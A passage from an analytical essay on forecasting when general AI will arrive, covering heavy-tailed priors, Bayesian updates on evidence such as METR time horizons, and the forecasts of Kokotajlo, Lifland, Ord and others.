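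The Kaplan-Meier estimator corrects for this only if someone has recorded the open problems. AI Impacts listed conjectures that Wikipedia still mentions, and people may have forgotten many old ones that nobody solved. If so, the true rate of success is lower than 0.59% a year. Bergal also suspected that people remember very recently solved conjectures more often, and that especially hard conjectures are more likely to become notable. The last effect would make the listed conjectures harder than average, so it works in the opposite direction. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

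Recent AI results have the same gap. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Terence Tao said that AI models are good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, but that their results are "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Judged only by the published successes, open problems would look easier than they are.

This does undermine forecasts for general AI that rely on a list of successful technologies, because such a list leaves out unsolved problems like general AI. If for each of Davidson's 11 technologies there were another that people had pursued without success for longer than any of the 11 took, the share completed within 75 years would fall from 55% to 27%. A better sample would list problems when people first propose them and follow every one, including those later abandoned.

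### Why a mixed group looks heavy-tailed

The hazard for a group of problems can fall even if the hazard for each problem stays constant. Suppose half the problems have a 5% chance of being solved each year and the other half have a 0.2% chance. At the start, people solve 2.6% of the group per year. After 50 years they solve 0.6% of the remaining problems per year, and after a century 0.24%, because nearly all the easy problems have been solved.

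This doesn't show that research becomes less productive as a problem gets older. A forecaster who knew that a problem was one of the easy ones should keep expecting a 5% chance of a solution each year, however long the search had lasted.

But this mixture of easier and harder problems doesn't undermine the use of a heavy tail for general AI. We don't know which kind of problem general AI is, and the longer it stays unsolved, the more likely it is to be one of the hard ones, so the group's falling hazard is the right one to use. In the same way, an unknown constant hazard produces a Pareto distribution if the hazards in the group follow a gamma distribution.

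The mixture does make extrapolation risky. In this example, the hazard falls by a factor of eleven in the first century and then hardly at all, because it can't go below 0.2%. Someone who fitted a power law to the first century would expect it to keep falling. The far tail depends on the hardest problems, which are the least likely to be on a list of solved problems.

A mixture of easy and hard conjectures would also make the yearly rate of solutions fall as conjectures get older, but the AI Impacts data show no fall. Either the conjectures on the list are about equally hard, or growing effort has made up for the loss of the easy ones. Only the second explanation supports a heavy tail over effort.

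### When the approach may be wrong

All of these estimates measure a failed search by a single quantity, such as the years or researchers spent. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, by Nicholas Wu, models a search in which failure may mean a wrong approach or a hard problem, so how the solver divides effort between approaches also matters. Wu gives general AI as an example, because a researcher may not know which type of model to use or how large it would have to be.

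Suppose each approach has a 30% chance of being valid, and a flawed one never succeeds. A valid approach succeeds at a rate of 0.2 per unit of effort if the problem is easy and 0.02 if it is hard. The forecaster initially considers the two equally likely. The table shows the chance that the problem is easy, given that the solver has failed.

| Effort spent without success | All on one approach | Spread equally over ten approaches | All on an approach known to be valid |
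|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 44% | 38% | 14% |
| 50 units | 46% | 14% | 0.01% |

If we knew the approach was valid, failing after 50 units of effort would make it almost certain that the problem is hard. If the solver spent all 50 units on one untested approach, the failure mostly shows that the approach is flawed, and we learn very little about the difficulty. We learn much more if the effort was spread over ten approaches, because it's unlikely that all ten were flawed.

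The hazard can also rise in this model when the solver switches approaches. After 10 failed units of work on one approach, another unit on it has about a 0.8% chance of success, while a unit on a new approach has about a 3% chance. A Pareto distribution over total effort has a hazard that only falls, so it can't represent this jump. Wu also shows that the solver should spend more and more effort on existing approaches, including abandoned ones, before trying each new one.

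AI researchers have followed roughly this pattern with neural networks, which many of them gave up on and later returned to. How much we can learn from their 70 years of failure about the difficulty of general AI therefore depends on how many different approaches they tried, and how thoroughly. If they spent most of their effort on a few approaches that could never have worked, the record is weaker evidence that the problem is hard than the simple update implies. A forecaster who thinks that researchers have recently found a promising new approach has a reason to raise the hazard, but has to judge how likely that approach is to be valid, and a list of solved problems helps little with that.

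## How far should the abilities of present AI systems override the prior?

These priors use only one fact about progress in AI, which is that nobody has succeeded yet. Davidson imagined a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that general AI still didn't exist. He left out "anything relating to the achievements and methodologies of AI R&D", including any estimate of how far along researchers are. The forecaster isn't even allowed to use the fact that current systems are still some way from the goal.

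Cotton-Barratt pointed out the cost of this for a Pareto distribution, which implies that "there's always a nontrivial chance of solving the problem at any minute". With α = 1 and 70 years of failure, that chance is about 1 in 37 million per minute, which is harmless, but it comes to 1.4% over a year. In 1970, after only 14 years, the same distribution gave a 7% chance of general AI within a year, although anyone who worked with the computers of the time could see that it wasn't that close. (Figures in this section that have no named source are illustrative calculations.)

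Davidson wrote that we should rely less on his forecast as we grow more confident in evidence about AI systems themselves. For example, he saw no use in a prior over the next iPhone's release date if Apple has announced it. Our evidence about general AI is weaker than such an announcement, so we have to combine it with the prior.

### A worked update

The log-uniform prior over training computation from 5 × 10^26 to 10^41 operations gives each of its 14.3 factors of ten a 7% chance of containing D. A forecaster who sees signs that general AI is near, such as AI systems completing long professional tasks, must judge how likely those signs would be if D lay within the next factor of ten and if it lay further away. Suppose these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2 (both numbers are invented).

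We multiply the probability of each case by the probability of seeing the signs in that case, then scale the results so they add up to 100%. The near case gives 0.07 × 0.9 = 0.063, and the far case gives 0.93 × 0.2 = 0.186. The posterior probability that D lies within the next factor of ten is 0.063/(0.063 + 0.186), or about 25%.

If the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow tenfold in about 17 months, and the forecaster now gives general AI a 25% chance of arriving in that time. The chance for each later factor of ten falls from 7% to 5.6%. These later chances remain equal because the signs were equally likely wherever in that range D lay.

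The table varies the second invented number and also the upper end of the prior.

| Probability of the signs if D is near / far | D within the next factor of ten, prior ending at 10^41 | The same, prior ending at 10^60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.9 | 7% | 3% |
| 0.9 / 0.5 | 12% | 5% |
| 0.9 / 0.2 | 25% | 12% |
| 0.9 / 0.05 | 58% | 36% |
| 0.9 / 0.01 | 87% | 74% |

Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so 0.45 and 0.1 would give the same result as 0.9 and 0.2. The chance of seeing such signs when general AI is still far off (the false-alarm rate) affects the answer much more than the choice between 10^41 and 10^60.

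A sharp cutoff after one factor of ten is artificial, and a more gradual one shifts more of the probability. Suppose the signs have a probability of 0.9 if D lies within the next factor of ten, 0.6 if it lies in the second, 0.4 in the third, and 0.2 beyond that. The first three factors of ten then hold 46% of the probability, up from 21% before the update.

The absence of these signs is also evidence. A forecaster who used the original two numbers, looked for the signs and found none would lower the chance for the next factor of ten from 7% to 0.9%. Davidson recommended a correction in this direction in 2021, because AI systems were nowhere near humans at running a company, writing a novel or conducting scientific research. He thought the size of the correction should depend on how wide the gap was, how quickly and steadily it was closing, and how sure we were of these judgements. The gap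 in research has since narrowed, most visibly in mathematics, where AI systems have begun to solve open problems.

### How often do such signs mislead?

The history of the field suggests a high rate of false alarms. Many of the experts in Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions expected human-level AI by dates that have since passed, so something must have wrongly persuaded them that it was within reach. But many of them relied on impressions, whereas we can now measure what AI systems do, so their record may overstate how often today's signs would mislead us.

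Cotton-Barratt's warning that one sub-question may account for nearly all of the difficulty is a more specific reason for doubt. If general AI needs one missing ability, such as the continual learning that Patel thought models lacked, then impressive progress on everything else is likely whether D is near or far. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of such an obstacle, and that if it exists, the signs have a probability of 0.9 wherever D lies. The probability of the signs when D is far then rises from 0.2 to 0.55, and the posterior probability that D lies within the next factor of ten falls from 25% to 11%.

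Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. If two measures of progress were independent and each had the invented probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, seeing both would raise the chance for the next factor of ten to 60%. If they rise together because they largely test the same skills, the second adds almost nothing and the chance stays near 25%. Most benchmarks of AI ability are closer to the second case, since a better model usually improves on many of them at once.

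Davidson noted that his models treat growth in the number of AI researchers only as more effort. Rapid growth is also some evidence of progress, since people join a field partly because earlier work in it went well. This evidence overlaps with the other signs, because investors and students react to the same results as forecasters do.

### What the measurements show

METR rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled human, then measures the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that month and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its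 current tasks, so it can't tell how far the newest systems exceed that.

Davidson said his prior would be less useful if there were a measure of how much of the work is complete, and METR's time horizon comes close to being one. His examples of such measures were the number of transistors on a chip and US income per person, which have risen steadily enough that people can extrapolate when each will reach a given level. In METR's table, the horizon's doubling time was 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days over the whole record since 2019.

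If the time horizon of AI systems keeps doubling at a steady rate, a forecaster can be very uncertain about the horizon general AI requires but only moderately uncertain about when systems will reach it. Suppose the forecaster has no idea whether general AI needs a horizon of one working week or of a whole 40-year career, which is 2,000 times longer. Starting from 16 hours and doubling every four months, AI systems would reach a week in about five months and a career in about four years. But this assumes that the trend continues and that being able to do long tasks of the kind METR tests is enough for general AI. A system could do a month of programming and still be unable to learn a new job as a person would.

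Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows the same weakness more clearly. It rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Extrapolating to general AI also requires knowing how much progress is left, which the index can't measure because nobody knows which score, if any, corresponds to general AI.

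### Forecasts that use this evidence

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives their median dates for AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a more demanding target than matching an ordinary human. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2030 in late 2020, 2027 in late 2022 and December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then to January 2035. The older figures are rougher, and some are inferred from other questions.

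These forecasts have since moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's next update reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence.

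The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that general AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting. The definition is demanding, since AI must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

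The experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%), so their overall median is later than 2050. This adjustment is easy to forget when comparing the panel with forecasters who don't set aside probability for "not this century".

In 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote on the Lindy effect, gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI. He loosely defined this as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

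The table shows how strong the evidence would have to be to move Davidson's prior to each of these forecasts. It uses his prior with N = 300 and one virtual success, counts calendar years from 1956, and assumes no success by the end of 2026. The last column gives how many times more likely the evidence must be if general AI arrives by the given date than if it doesn't.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Chance by that date from Davidson's prior | Strength of evidence needed |
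|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | about 40% by 2050 | 6.1% | 10 |
| Ord | 50% by 2038 | 3.1% | 31 |
| Lifland, January 2026 | 50% by January 2035 | 2.1% | 46 |
| Kokotajlo, January 2026 | 50% by December 2030 | 1.1% | 92 |

None of them reached a forecast this way, and their definitions differ, so the ratios are only a rough guide. Counting researcher-years, with Davidson's central inputs, instead of calendar years cuts the ratios by about half. Still, even the most cautious forecast in the table implies that the evidence from present AI systems is strong. If signs like today's had even a 5% chance of appearing while general AI was still decades away, the ratio could be at most 20, so a ratio of 92 would be hard to defend.

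A forecaster can depart from a model's results, as Lifland did in April 2025. Two versions of the project's model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he chose 2030, partly because the models might be flawed or missing important factors and partly because other approaches pointed to later dates.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord argued that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His own 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years. He gave two main reasons. First, well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range must assume few of their peers see the matter more clearly than they do. Second, many of these people have wide distributions themselves. For example, Kokotajlo, a prominent advocate of short timelines, gave only a 27% chance of reaching his milestone by the end of 2028, his most likely year. His 80% interval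 ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

A single date leaves out most of the information in a forecast. The AI Futures Project complained that newspapers had compared its old most likely year with its new median and reported the difference as a change of mind. The most likely year and the median of the same skewed distribution can be years apart, and for a Pareto distribution the most likely moment is always the present.

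Ord's distribution is close to a shifted Pareto, the form that Davidson's framework produces. A shifted Pareto with the same median and 90% point as Ord's distribution has α of about 1.07 and a shift of about 13 years. Davidson's central prior, updated on the failures up to 2026, has α = 1 and a shift of 370 years. On this reading, the evidence about present AI systems shortened the time scale by a factor of nearly 30 but hardly changed the heaviness of the tail. The fit is worse in the near term, where the fitted Pareto gives a 20% chance within three years and Ord gives 10%. Davidson recommended this sort of reduction in near-term probability for someone who can see that general AI isn't quite here.

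Disagreement among experts is a weaker reason for a broad distribution than it may seem. Averaging their differing forecasts gives a broad distribution even if one expert has good evidence and the others have none, so the breadth may reflect our difficulty in telling who is right. But for a reader who can't judge between the experts, that difficulty is part of the uncertainty, so Ord's conclusion still holds.

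Ord thought governments and academics should hedge more against transformative AI arriving early, but suspected that people already working on AI risk were neglecting projects that take five years or more. A book, for example, needs about five years to have an effect, and he gave transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. The risk of being too late therefore reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth, which matters less than the difference between a person's best project and their second best.

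Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with many of these points but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave a 25% chance of AI fully automating AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Deferring to other experts would widen his distribution and move its median later, but he thought this made little difference to what people should do. In his view, work matters more if AI arrives soon, because fewer people are working on the problem, the risks are greater, and it is easier to plan for a world much like today's. He also expected work aimed at short timelines to be more useful if AI took longer than work aimed at long timelines would be if AI arrived soon.

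The two disagree more about how much to weight each part of the distribution than about its shape. Ord accepted that direct work on safety has extra value now because few people do it, and that this can outweigh the chance that a project finishes too late. A forecaster could find both distributions reasonable and still agree with either side about what to do.

### Do the long tails come from ignorance or from slower growth?

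General AI could take a long time to build because researchers may have much further to go than we think, or because their progress may slow. In a blog reply about its forecasts for an automated coder, the AI Futures Project gave both reasons for the long right tail, citing the structure of the distribution itself and the expectation that computation and human labour will grow more slowly in later years.

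We can separate the two with the log-uniform prior over training computation. The table gives the median wait, with the 80% interval in brackets, for a forecaster who thinks general AI may need up to 14.3 more factors of ten and for one who is sure it needs no more than 4.

| | Training runs keep growing fivefold a year | Growth slows to 1.4-fold after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 14.3 more factors of ten | 10 years (2 to 18) | 30 years (2 to 69) |
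| Up to 4 more factors of ten | 3 years (0.6 to 5) | 3 years (0.6 to 6) |

A forecaster who doesn't know the scale but expects fast growth to continue has an 80% interval that ends after 18 years. Expecting slower growth hardly affects a forecaster who knows the scale, because general AI would probably arrive before the slowdown. An interval like Ord's requires both ignorance of the scale and an expectation of slower growth. Forecasters whose distributions have long tails must therefore believe that the remaining distance could be very large and that inputs can't keep growing at the present rate, unless they allow for other delays, such as a missing idea that more computation won't supply.

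For the same reason, a long tail in years doesn't show that a forecaster has a Pareto-like distribution over effort. The log-uniform in the table has an upper limit, and its tail in years comes from the slowdown. To tell which of the two a forecaster holds, we would have to ask for a distribution over computation as well as over dates.

### Is general AI already here?

Some people think researchers have already built general AI. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that the best systems of the time should count as AGI. Ord would set the bar higher, but agreed that the question was already debatable. He compared AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Climbers can't say at which step they entered it, but the idea of the cloud is useful when they plan the route from the ground.

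In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar environments that humans can always solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, explained in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the score relied on software around the model that used features designed by OpenAI. On the foundation's standard software, the model scored 62.7%. The foundation said it wasn't claiming that Astra is AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that it is, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026).

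If general AI must do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, the critics who deny that it already exists have the better case. One test, even a hard one, covers few of those tasks, and a high score depends partly on the software around the model. Someone with a looser definition can reasonably say that the search is over, and would then have no use for the posterior over D. Those who reject that claim would keep a prior that one more year of failure barely changes.

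Ord tried to avoid this dispute by forecasting effects on the world instead. One critic replied that his threshold is just as vague, because people may disagree for years about whether AI could take over from humanity. Ord agreed that it was vague but thought precise targets had a different problem. For example, a forecast of when AI could do 99% of remote jobs depends heavily on the last few jobs, which may stay with humans for legal or personal reasons that have little to do with AI's abilities.

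### Has the taxi started?

Fallenstein and Mennen (MIRI, 2013) use a Pareto distribution to forecast the start of the "taxi" phase, when we will know roughly how much more progress general AI requires. If that phase has already started, the distribution no longer applies.

The case for letting present abilities override the prior is that forecasters now have measured trends, explicit models and dates they are willing to defend. In February 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. The AI Futures Project's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much more computation an automated coder would need. In 2013 nobody had the data to build such a model.

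The case against is that these forecasts still disagree about how much work remains, which should be clear by now if present abilities reveal it. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a later date still, though for their own demanding definition. The individual forecasts are also very wide. Kokotajlo's 80% interval, for example, runs from about one year to more than 25. When his median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, the expected wait fell by about 40% in three months. Someone who knew how much work remained would rarely need to revise the estimate so much.

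Amodei's confidence doesn't settle the matter, since many earlier experts were sure of dates that have passed. We now have a fairly good idea of how fast AI is improving but a poor idea of how far it has to go, so by Fallenstein and Mennen's definition the taxi ride has probably not started for the field as a whole. It may never be a separate stage, since Ord expected the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us. If he is right, we may learn how much progress was needed only when general AI arrives.

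A forecaster can give some weight to current trends and some to the prior. Suppose someone puts 70% on a trend forecast that gives an 80% chance of general AI within ten years, and 30% on Davidson's prior, which gives 2.6%. The combined chance is 57%, nearly all of it from the trend forecast. If ten years pass without general AI, the weight on the trend forecast should fall to 32% and the weight on the prior should rise to 68%, because the trend forecast gave that outcome only a 20% chance.
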